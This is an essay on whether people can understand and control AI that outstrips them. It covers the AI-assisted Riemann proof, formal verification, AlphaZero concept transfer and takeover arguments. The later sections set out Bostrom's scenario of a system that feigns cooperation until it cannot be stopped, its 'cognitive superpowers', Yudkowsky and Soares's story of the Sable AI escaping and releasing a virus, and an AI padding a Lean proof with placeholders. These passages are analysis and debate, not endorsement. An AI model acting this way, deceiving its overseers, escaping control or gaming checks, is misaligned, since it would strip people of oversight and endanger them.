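Explanations in ordinary mathematical language soon followed. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude and two other AI systems to write an account of the ideas behind the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his 22 November version is 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack a proof that people can easily follow. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* adds that Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements conflict, much as a positive whole number divisible by 2<sup>100</sup> cannot be smaller than 2<sup>100</sup>, and the conflict eventually yields the estimates the proof needs.

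AI also did much of the work on two full-length reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. By about the start of December, nobody had independently reviewed either in full. On 29 November another group announced that it had extended the method to a broader family of functions. The new code compiles, but it assumes three results from the literature, and somebody still has to check that the code states them correctly.

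### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked for almost twelve years, without AI, on a different approach to a broader form of the hypothesis, and had planned to spend another year on it. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, told The Washington Post that if they had said nothing, people would have concluded that human creativity now required AI.

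If the draft is right, a person was within about a year of the same result, and the machine's lead was much smaller than it looked. But Masullo says the draft is not fit to submit. Conrad called it credible and without major gaps, yet Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* describes a note on page 522 in which Masullo reminds himself to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Within about eight hours of its being posted, readers using AI models had also reported problems in the argument. Until somebody resolves them, the draft is weak evidence that people could have proved the hypothesis unaided.

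### A precedent from 1976

The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem was also too long for anyone to check by hand. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that every map must contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of countries, then used a computer to show that a map containing any of these could not be the smallest map to need a fifth colour. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because they could not check the computer's part and learned little from it.

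Later work made the proof more reliable and somewhat shorter. In the 1990s four mathematicians cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof. But after nearly half a century there was still no proof that a person could check without a computer. People understand the plan of the argument, but they have no reason, other than a long calculation, why all 633 arrangements work.

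The Riemann proof could end up the same way, with its 15-step outline becoming standard teaching while part of the estimate remains so detailed that only programs check it. The details might instead turn out to follow from a few general ideas, as Alpöge expects. He wrote that his intuition is that the argument will be "massively simplified".

### Is the gap closing?

Litt distinguishes between a proof that is badly explained and one that is too complex to understand in a lifetime. When the Riemann proof came out, it was hard to tell which it was. A mathematician who read one line of Lean a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 145 years to read the original code and less than eight months to read the 76,000-line version. Reading every line isn't the same as understanding the proof, and the shorter version packs more into each line. But five days of rewriting were enough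 to shorten the code this much, so most of its original length had nothing to do with the difficulty of the mathematics. Another machine proof from 2026, of a weaker result, was reportedly shortened from 49 pages to half a page.

The proof also uses familiar ideas. Stepanov's method, theta lifts and elliptic curves were all in the literature before Claude existed, and specialists can study any of them. The combination and the length of the chain of reasoning were new. Mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that looks like a concept people could not form, as one would expect if the gap between machine and human understanding exists only in practice.

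The case for a lasting gap depends more on the pace of discovery than on this one proof. A year earlier, mathematicians could usually ask whoever wrote a proof to explain it. Now machines produce proofs much faster than people can absorb them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, who said two weeks after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page proof. At this pace, people could keep falling further behind even if they were able to understand every proof, as they would with Bostrom's fast minds.

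Tao had warned about this before the Riemann proof. At Stanford in the spring, he argued that mathematicians should judge a proof by "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", and he called the work of simplifying and explaining it "proof digestion" (The Stanford Daily, *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers*, 2026). In an October lecture at Caltech he went further, saying that blindly optimising problem-solving alone is now "actively harmful to the long-term health of mathematics" (The Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*). He has also compared AI companies' work on such problems to strip-mining, which removes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

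Other mathematicians make the same complaint about the Riemann proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer this at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. That was fair in the first days, but Rubinstein's outline begins to answer the question, though he needed AI to write it.

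It is less clear whether Claude understood the proof better than people did. It had found a step that Alpöge had not, and it later replaced some arguments with simpler ones, which takes more than looking up answers. The bloated first version is evidence against this, because if understanding is compression, a system that fully grasped its own argument should have been able to explain it more briefly from the start. But nobody had asked for a short version, and Alpöge said he should have cleaned up the code himself. Claude also had a skilled guide in Alpöge, whom the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared to a very skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

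On balance, the evidence suggests that the gap between machine and human understanding of this proof is a practical one and is closing. It doesn't show that the wider gap is closing, since AI also did much of the simplifying and explaining. If people were unable in principle to understand the proof, attempts to shorten it would eventually stall at something nobody could learn even in parts, and there was no sign of that by the start of December.

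### Bostrom's solar system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis. It turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer. The example illustrates a point about goals, that a machine with only this one would have no reason to leave anything for anyone else.

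Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to produce the proof, using existing computers. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who never claimed that the proof would need a solar system. It also doesn't show that his worry was misplaced, because the proof was not Claude's only goal, and Claude worked under the direction of a person who decided when the job was done. Bostrom also describes a machine told to make exactly a million paper clips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it keeps using resources to check. The people who verified the Riemann proof stopped once several independent checkers had agreed.

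Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, was more alarmed by the proof itself. He called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary", a result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously capable AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but shows that the process works. He argued that the methods should work on anything that can be tested definitively, including making AI better at building AI.

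His argument is plausible for subjects where programs can check the answers, as they could here. Improvements to AI are harder to check than a Lean proof, because people have to run experiments and decide what counts as better. Understanding AI suggests that AI models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, because the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

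## Could people check or learn from a system that understands more than they do?

Because programs had checked every step of the Riemann proof, mathematicians could trust it before anyone understood it. A system that understood the world better than people do would presumably also produce plans, designs and advice, and no program can check most of these. People would have to decide whether to act on them while knowing less about the subject than the system did.

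### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky has long used a chess example to explain what people can know about a mind better than their own. A weak player facing a grandmaster can predict that she will lose, but not which moves he will make. Her confidence depends on believing that he wants to win and that he is good at finding winning moves. If he has secretly decided to let her win, her prediction will be wrong even if she is right about his skill.

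People could expect a superior mind's plan to achieve whatever that mind was aiming at, but this would reassure them only if they knew the aim. They might not be able to work it out by reading the plan. Yudkowsky imagines sending the design of an air conditioner to the eleventh century. Craftsmen could follow the drawings and make every part, yet the cold air would surprise them, because nobody then knew how the pressure of a gas affects its temperature. He concludes that people could not inspect a much more intelligent system's plan and tell whether its results would be good.

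The craftsmen could still switch the machine on in an empty room and see what it did. Trials like this work well when the effects appear quickly and people can undo them. They work badly for a drug that causes harm after twenty years, and hardly at all for a plan that people can carry out only once. Yudkowsky's conclusion is most convincing for these one-time plans.

### Finding and checking

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, a person could try dividing 8,051 by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third, which is 83. Checking the answer, 83 and 97, takes only one multiplication. An ordinary computer using the best known methods would need far longer than a lifetime to factor a well-chosen 600-digit number, but a phone could check the answer in well under a second.

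Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of Metamath, a language for formal proofs whose checker is only 300 lines long. The time the checker needs grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of possible proofs grows exponentially. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, there are 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences to search. A mathematician who guessed the right halfway point could search for each half separately, leaving about 2.1 million sequences. The checker goes through 40 steps either way and doesn't need the mathematician's insight.

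Many claims have no such check. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route through fifty towns is shorter than 2,000 kilometres by adding up the distances, but nobody knows a method that can always quickly confirm that no shorter route exists. Similarly, no single observation can show that a drug is harmless, although one well-documented case of liver damage can show that it is harmful. The claim that an AI system is safe is also of this kind, because it means that none of a vast number of possible accidents will happen.

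### Twenty rounds with two graphs

Questioning can sometimes settle even a claim that something is impossible. In the 1980s the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found an example involving graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs match if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Anyone who knows the right relabelling can easily prove that two graphs match. To prove that they differ, one has to rule out every relabelling, and 20 points have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> of them.

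Suppose graph A joins six points in a single ring, and graph B joins six points in two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, and two lines meet at every point, so simple counting doesn't distinguish them. Anyone can see the difference in so small a case, but with thousands of points it might be invisible to a person. If a powerful machine claims that two such graphs differ, she can test the claim as follows:

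1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and shows the machine the result.
3. The machine has to say which graph she started from.

If the graphs differ and the machine can tell them apart, it will always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, a shuffled copy of A is just as likely to look any particular way as a shuffled copy of B. The machine then has to guess, and it passes each round with a chance of ½. Its chance of passing twenty rounds is

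(½)<sup>20</sup> = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the person can be almost certain that the graphs differ, although she still doesn't know how. She doesn't have to trust the machine, but she must keep the coin toss secret, since a machine that could see it would pass every round.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that similar questioning could settle much harder problems, including who would win many board games from a given position if the number of moves is limited. The questioner would not need an enormous amount of computing power, though the machine might. However, all these problems can be stated exactly in mathematics, unlike a question such as "Will this tax reform reduce poverty?"

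### Proofs of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use the gap between finding and checking to control AI. They would trust a powerful system only if it came with a formal proof that it obeyed certain rules. However intelligent the system was, it could not prove a false theorem. Their proposal has three steps:

1. AI systems discover the knowledge and methods that a task requires.
2. AI systems turn these into ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification.
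3. Chips and operating systems check the proof, and refuse to run powerful code that lacks one.

People would write the specification, with help from AI, and keep control of the checker, but they would not need to understand the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the final code would generally not be a neural network, because neural networks are too messy inside to prove much about. They would also require proofs for physical devices, so that a laboratory machine would not make a piece of DNA without a proof that the DNA was safe.

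They argue that nothing weaker than a proof of safety would be enough. Kurt Gödel proved that any statement that is true in every situation its premises allow has a proof. So if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way for the system to be unsafe, and a sufficiently intelligent adversary might find it.

The theorem does not guarantee that the proof is short enough to use. A device with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could finish a proof that examined them one at a time. A system could therefore be safe even though nobody could prove it. The proof would also cover only a formal description of the system, and a real device can fail in ways the description leaves out.

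Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's forecast has held up well. In 2023 the best example of a verified operating system was seL4, which had taken people enormous effort. They admitted that AI could not yet write such proofs at the necessary scale. By the end of 2026 Claude had written millions of lines of formal mathematics, so a lack of skill at writing proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

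### What the proof would have to prove

Writing a specification is harder. Nobody has stated "Don't harm humans" as exactly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this, but answer that proofs would already be valuable for rules that are easy to state, such as one that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials.

If a drone must stay at least ten metres away from people, a proof might show that its code always turns it away when its sensors report someone closer. The proof would not cover a person the sensors missed, or a heavy load that the drone dropped from eleven metres up. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors among the problems still to solve, and engineers could add a rule about loads. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and a system that understood the world better than its designers might identify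 dangers they had not thought of.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that a proof needs a complete set of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not have. Even if they did, engineers could seldom measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a biological product safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't even know what much of the body's RNA does. He welcomes verified software but denies that it can replace other work on safety.

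These objections cast serious doubt on whether anyone could prove that a superintelligence would do no harm, but they are much weaker against proofs about software, whose rules are exact because people made them. A proof that an AI system could not break out of the computer it runs on would be useful, even if it did not cover what the system might persuade people to do.

Formal mathematics can also contain hidden mistakes. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to translate OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory. In one attempt, an AI system filled the gap with placeholders that Lean accepted although they proved nothing. In the other, the researchers assumed the two deepest results without proof. A mathematician can spot either problem by reading the definitions and assumptions,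 but only if she knows what they should contain.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once, a limit that does not depend on biology or on mistakes. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

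Such a conflict can arise with a simple program that asks the system whether the program itself will ever stop. If the system answers "yes", the program runs for ever, and if it answers anything else, the program stops. A safe system can't answer "yes" or "no", because either answer would be false. It has to say that it doesn't know, and the program stops. People who trust the system can work this out in advance, so they can answer a question that it can't.

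This result depends on very strict definitions, under which a single contrived question can stop a system from counting as an AGI, even if it is far ahead of people in every science. The same trick works on people, since nobody can truthfully say "no" when asked whether she is about to say "no". The theorem rules out a system that combines perfect performance with perfect reliability, but not one that understands almost everything better than people do and is very rarely wrong.

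### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If people could learn what a system knows, they could judge more of its work for themselves. Some of the best evidence that they can comes from chess. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game entirely by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. But in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human chess concepts from its internal activity. This overlap makes it more plausible that people could learn some of the other concepts it uses.

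Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for ideas that AlphaZero used and people did not. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and searched for a list of numbers v, mostly zeros, that satisfied

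v · z<sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sup>−</sup>

at each step. Here z<sup>+</sup> is the network's internal activity along the preferred continuation, z<sup>−</sup> is its activity along a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If AlphaZero preferred a continuation because it gained space on the board, for example, v might measure space.

Most of the candidates were useless or already familiar. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried each candidate concept on an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions involving that concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games, which eliminated 27.1% of the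 rest. About 17 in every thousand candidates would survive both stages.

The researchers then worked with four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held world championship titles. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

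| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, scored the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, an apparent waste of time that provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmaster solved two out of four puzzles on the concept, up from none.

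The experiment is encouraging, but it was small, and Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. The researchers also point out that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for surprising moves. A comparison group that studied equally surprising solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts.

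It is also unclear how much the grandmasters understood. The researchers admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a single concept have in common, and they describe the concepts only tentatively. The players got better at handling new cases, which is part of understanding, but nobody could say exactly what they had learned. Chess students often learn from groups of similar puzzles too, but a good coach can usually state the principle afterwards.

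What people can learn from a machine also depends on what they already know. Park recalls a small neural network that researchers had trained to do modular arithmetic without telling it how. Modular arithmetic is the kind people use with clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. When the researchers examined the network's weights, they found that it represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added numbers by combining the rotations. They could recognise this method because they knew the relevant mathematics, Fourier analysis. Someone who had never studied it would have seen wave patterns in the weights without recognising the method.

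### Go after AlphaGo

Go players have had years to learn from machines that play better than they do. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves that nobody had tried before, and these tended to be better than earlier novel moves.

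One example is an early invasion of the corner in Go. Teachers used to warn that it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board, but AlphaGo's successors played it often. Professionals soon adopted it, as one would expect if the gap in understanding existed only in practice. They had no formal proof that the move was good, but they learned from the programs' games and by trying the ideas themselves.

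The study gives less evidence about why the players improved. They may have understood the new ideas or only memorised the openings the programs played most often. The program that rated the moves would also have given high marks to any player who copied its style, although copying a much stronger player is usually a good way to win. Go is an easy subject to learn from a machine, because a player can repeat a position as often as she likes and finds out within hours whether she has won. Learning economics from a superhuman system would be harder, because people cannot repeat a recession.

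### Relying on judgments nobody can examine

If people can't check a system's advice or learn enough to judge it, they may follow it anyway because it has been right before. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy. The prediction's content gives no reason to believe it, so any reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the oracle's record.

A good record is evidence that a system is reliable, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system has made 1,000 independent decisions without a serious error, one can be 95% confident only that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.3%. At a million decisions a day, that would allow up to 3,000 serious errors daily. New cases may also differ from the old ones. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, won 14 games out of 15 against a program that was stronger than any professional.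 Another AI system had found a weakness in such programs, which this program's excellent record against normal opponents had not revealed. Pelrine used it to surround a large group of stones while the program played elsewhere, a danger most human players would have noticed.

Park worries that institutions are starting to rely on systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine. He says AI might advise on military logistics, financial risk and critical infrastructure, and warns that a system can be right so often that nobody can do without it. He proposes requiring AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that programs can check. This would help with some technical questions, but he concedes that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

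People would therefore still have to judge the premises and the question. Park fears that fewer people will be able to do so, since American universities have been training fewer mathematicians. George Washington University, for example, admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. His essay is an appeal for more funding. Budget cuts also don't show that people have stopped understanding AI systems. But training a mathematician takes years, so a country that let the skill decline could not quickly get it back.

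People have always relied on experts whose judgments they can't check, as most patients do with surgeons and most passengers do with pilots. Other surgeons and pilots can examine those decisions and explain any mistakes, but nobody could do that for a machine whose reasoning was beyond every expert. Oversight tends to weaken as the gap in ability between a system and its overseers grows.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) see a related problem in how companies decide whether to release AI systems. Engineers often write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Writing a good one used to require a thorough understanding of the system, so the document was evidence that its writers understood it. AI can now write a coherent safety case for people who don't understand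 the system, and pressure to release quickly leaves less time to read the case closely.

Barrett and colleagues propose assessing the person who makes the decision as well as the document. She would have to show that she understood the decision, how her organisation had framed it, the system in its setting, and the argument that the system was safe. She would have to reason about each of these, explain it, predict the effects of changes, challenge it, and revise her view when the evidence changed. These requirements are close to philosophers' criteria for understanding, and the proposal draws on Elgin's work. It also requires a list of the simplifications in the argument, with reasons for thinking each is accurate enough for the decision.

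The researchers applied the method to an imaginary robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, and it led them to change both the system's design and the safety argument. They also devised tests for the decision maker but have not yet tried them on anyone, so it is unclear whether the tests would distinguish a person who understands from one who has prepared well, possibly with coaching from a chatbot.

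The decision maker would also have to record what she did not understand and whether it mattered. This record might be the most useful part of the exercise when the system is far beyond human understanding. If she could not predict what the system would do in a new situation, or say what evidence would change her mind about it, she would have a reason to limit its use or not to release it.

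## Would a better grasp of the world bring power over it?

People can limit the use of a system whose behavior they can't predict, but only as long as they have the power to enforce the limits. Several writers argue that a system with a far better understanding of the world would end up with more power than its makers, whatever limits they had set. These writers often begin by comparing people with apes.

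### People and gorillas

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people could keep control of their own future alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the gorilla problem, because gorillas are much stronger than people yet now survive only where people leave them enough forest. Bostrom makes the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2016 edition), arguing that our fate would depend on the superintelligence just as the gorillas' fate now depends more on us than on them. He adds that, unlike the gorillas, we have the advantage of making the first move.

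Bostrom attributes our dominant position to a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals have. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to this in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the online reading group on Bostrom's book. Davis says our ancestors' brains grew much more before people appeared than they have since, without any comparable gain in power. He asks whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant's brain is about ten thousand times heavier than a mouse's, but elephants don't rule over mice.

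Human history gives Davis some support. People with brains like ours have existed for well over 100,000 years, and for nearly all that time they had no power over the fate of gorillas as a species. They gained it by accumulating tools, writing and organisation, while their brains hardly changed. But a machine trained on human writing would start with much of what people have accumulated, so it would not need thousands of years to catch up. The comparison shows that an advantage in understanding can eventually become overwhelming power, but not that it always does or how long it takes.

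### Six superpowers

Bostrom names six "cognitive superpowers" that would help a system take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, or improving its own abilities
- strategizing, or achieving distant goals against opposition
- social manipulation, such as persuading people to release it or support it
- hacking, to steal money and computing power or to escape
- technology research, to develop weapons, surveillance or spacecraft
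- economic productivity, to earn money for its other projects

He counts a system as having a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A program that hacked better than any person would not qualify unless it could also beat the world's security experts and all their tools. But one superpower might lead to others. A system that excelled only at AI research, for example, could give itself social skills.

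In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that gradually takes over the work of improving itself. It then prepares in secret, perhaps while pretending to be cooperative, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. By then it has a decisive strategic advantage, his term for technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination.

In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology twice defeated millions. Others reply that the Spanish also took rulers hostage, spread diseases to which they were immune, and had many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his AI forecasts, answers that a machine could have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the machine advising one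 of them. Having allies makes the scenario more plausible, but the machine would then depend on people who had their own plans and might stop helping.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the most pessimistic version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They expect such a system to have goals its makers did not intend, and they argue that people would lose any conflict with it.

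Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how people would lose to a superintelligence. An Aztec warrior watching the first Spanish ships arrive could not have guessed what a gun would do. To show that defeat is possible, they tell a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered virus. They present this as one possible course of events and expect a real superintelligence would find a better way to win.

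Arguments of this kind are hard to test. Barrett and colleagues applied their method for assessing a decision maker's understanding to the book's thesis as well as to their imaginary robotics company. They note that engineers can support a claim about a familiar system with direct measurements. Where uncertainty is extreme, support may have to come from theoretical arguments, which themselves need some connection to the evidence.

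Leaving aside whether a system would want power at all, the case that it could take power has three premises:

1. The system can turn its understanding into plans that would defeat human opposition.
2. The plans work without much trial and error.
3. Rivals, both people and other AI systems, can't catch up in time.

### Plans without rehearsal

The premise about trial and error is plausible in some subjects and not in others. In 1945 American physicists understood the simpler of their two atomic bomb designs so well that they never tested a complete one before using it, although they had done many experiments on its parts. Drug developers also know a great deal about their subject, yet roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials fail. A system that understood biology much better than we do would presumably fail less often, but it might need some facts that nobody had measured.

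Long plans are especially fragile. If a plan has 20 steps and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability

0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.36

Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% increases the chance that a 20-step plan works from about 0.36 to about 0.82. But if each step stays at 95% and the planner can retry a failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.25% of the time. The plan then works with probability 0.9975<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.95. Retrying helps more here than a large improvement in understanding. A system working in secret might not be able to retry, because a failed step could alert people to what it was doing.

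A system might avoid this problem by preferring short plans, testing them in simulations, or taking steps that would look innocent if they failed. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that people also have only one chance, since they can't learn from a mistake that kills them. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't make the machine's plan more likely to work.

### How large a lead would be enough

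Suppose two projects both double their capability every T months, and one started L months before the other. The leader is then always ahead by a factor of

2<sup>L/T</sup>

A six-month lead gives the following results.

| Time to double capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.4 times |
| Six months | 2 times |
| One month | 64 times |
| One week | about 67 million times |

The same head start can therefore be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how fast systems improve. The calculation also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, companies hire one another's staff, copy published methods and sometimes steal secrets. Grace argues that before a system becomes the main cause of its own progress, most of its improvement comes from the outside world. The rest of the world must therefore be improving at a similar pace during that period.

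Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, contributed a rough economic calculation to the same discussion. A project with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times more productive would do the work of $10 trillion, about an eighth of the world's output in 2014. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. Christiano thought governments would be more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company would be to steal everyone else's. He saw a greater danger in a sudden change in which resources are valuable. If AI research became by far the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

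The evidence so far doesn't support doubling times of weeks, since Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI to its own improvement was well below the self-sustaining level. In forecasting, one of the abilities a planner would need, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the best specialised systems. A six-month lead would matter much more if progress became much faster.

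### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a few months before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People have always increased their power by using tools, they say, so a machine should be compared with people who have AI to help them rather than with unaided people.

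Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a system's power depends on access, which institutions grant slowly. They distinguish between inventing a technology, turning it into useful products, and spreading those products through society. In an example from a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor say, diffusion runs decades behind what the technology can do. For example, a hospital won't let a model prescribe drugs just because it did well in an exam.

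*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) makes a similar complaint about writers who assume that artificial general intelligence would dissolve any human institution. Laws, ownership and official procedures do limit what even the cleverest person can do. But institutions can sometimes change quickly. Software companies, for example, took only a few years to adopt AI agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reason that chess exposes human limitations very clearly, while much of the error in forecasting comes from the unpredictability of events rather than from the forecaster. If the best human forecasters are already close to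 the limit of what anyone can predict, a superior mind has little room to do better.

### The limit from chaos

Weather is the best-known example of such a limit. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow until they dominate everything else. Suppose the initial error is e<sub>0</sub> and doubles every T days. After t days the error is

e(t) = e<sub>0</sub> · 2<sup>t/T</sup>

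If a forecast is useless once the error reaches some size E, it remains useful for

t = T · log<sub>2</sub>(E/e<sub>0</sub>)

days. Measuring the starting state k times more accurately therefore adds T · log<sub>2</sub> k days. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times better add only about 20 days, however well the forecaster reasons.

The real atmosphere may be even less predictable. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow faster than errors in large ones. If the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on, then all the halvings together would add less than four days, however good the instruments became.

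Chaos doesn't prevent every kind of prediction. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, and anyone can predict that next July in London will be warmer than next January. It is unclear how far the mathematics of weather applies to elections or wars, because nobody knows the equations for them or how fast errors grow. Some human activities are unpredictable because people make them so. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a game whose result was certain. Generals also try to be unpredictable, and traders remove a pattern from the market by betting on it.

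### Steering instead of predicting

A cyclist can't predict every small wobble on her way to work, but she gets there by correcting each one as it happens. This kind of correction can work even when errors grow fast enough to limit forecasts. Suppose an error doubles every two days, and each time it doubles, a controller removes three-quarters of it, leaving half of what there was before the doubling. After 20 days the error is 1/1,024 of its starting size, while without correction it would be 1,024 times its starting size.

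A controller only needs to see an error soon enough and have some way to reduce it. People can't steer the weather because they have no practical way to influence it, but a farmer can grow her tomatoes in a greenhouse and stop depending on the forecast. A planner can similarly choose actions that work in many possible futures, or make its surroundings more predictable. The limit chaos places on prediction is therefore a weak argument against the possibility of control. Steering does require access to the thing being steered, so Narayanan and Kapoor's point about access still stands.

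Short-range predictions can also add up. Suppose a bettor wins 55% of a series of even-money bets and always stakes a tenth of her money. After 1,000 bets, with 550 wins and 450 losses, she has

1.1<sup>550</sup> × 0.9<sup>450</sup> ≈ 150

times as much as she started with. None of her forecasts looks further ahead than the next bet. In a real market her growing stakes would move the prices against her, and other traders would try to copy her. A reader of *Superintelligence 8* suggests that the world would close its stock markets before it let a single trader own most of them.

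### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

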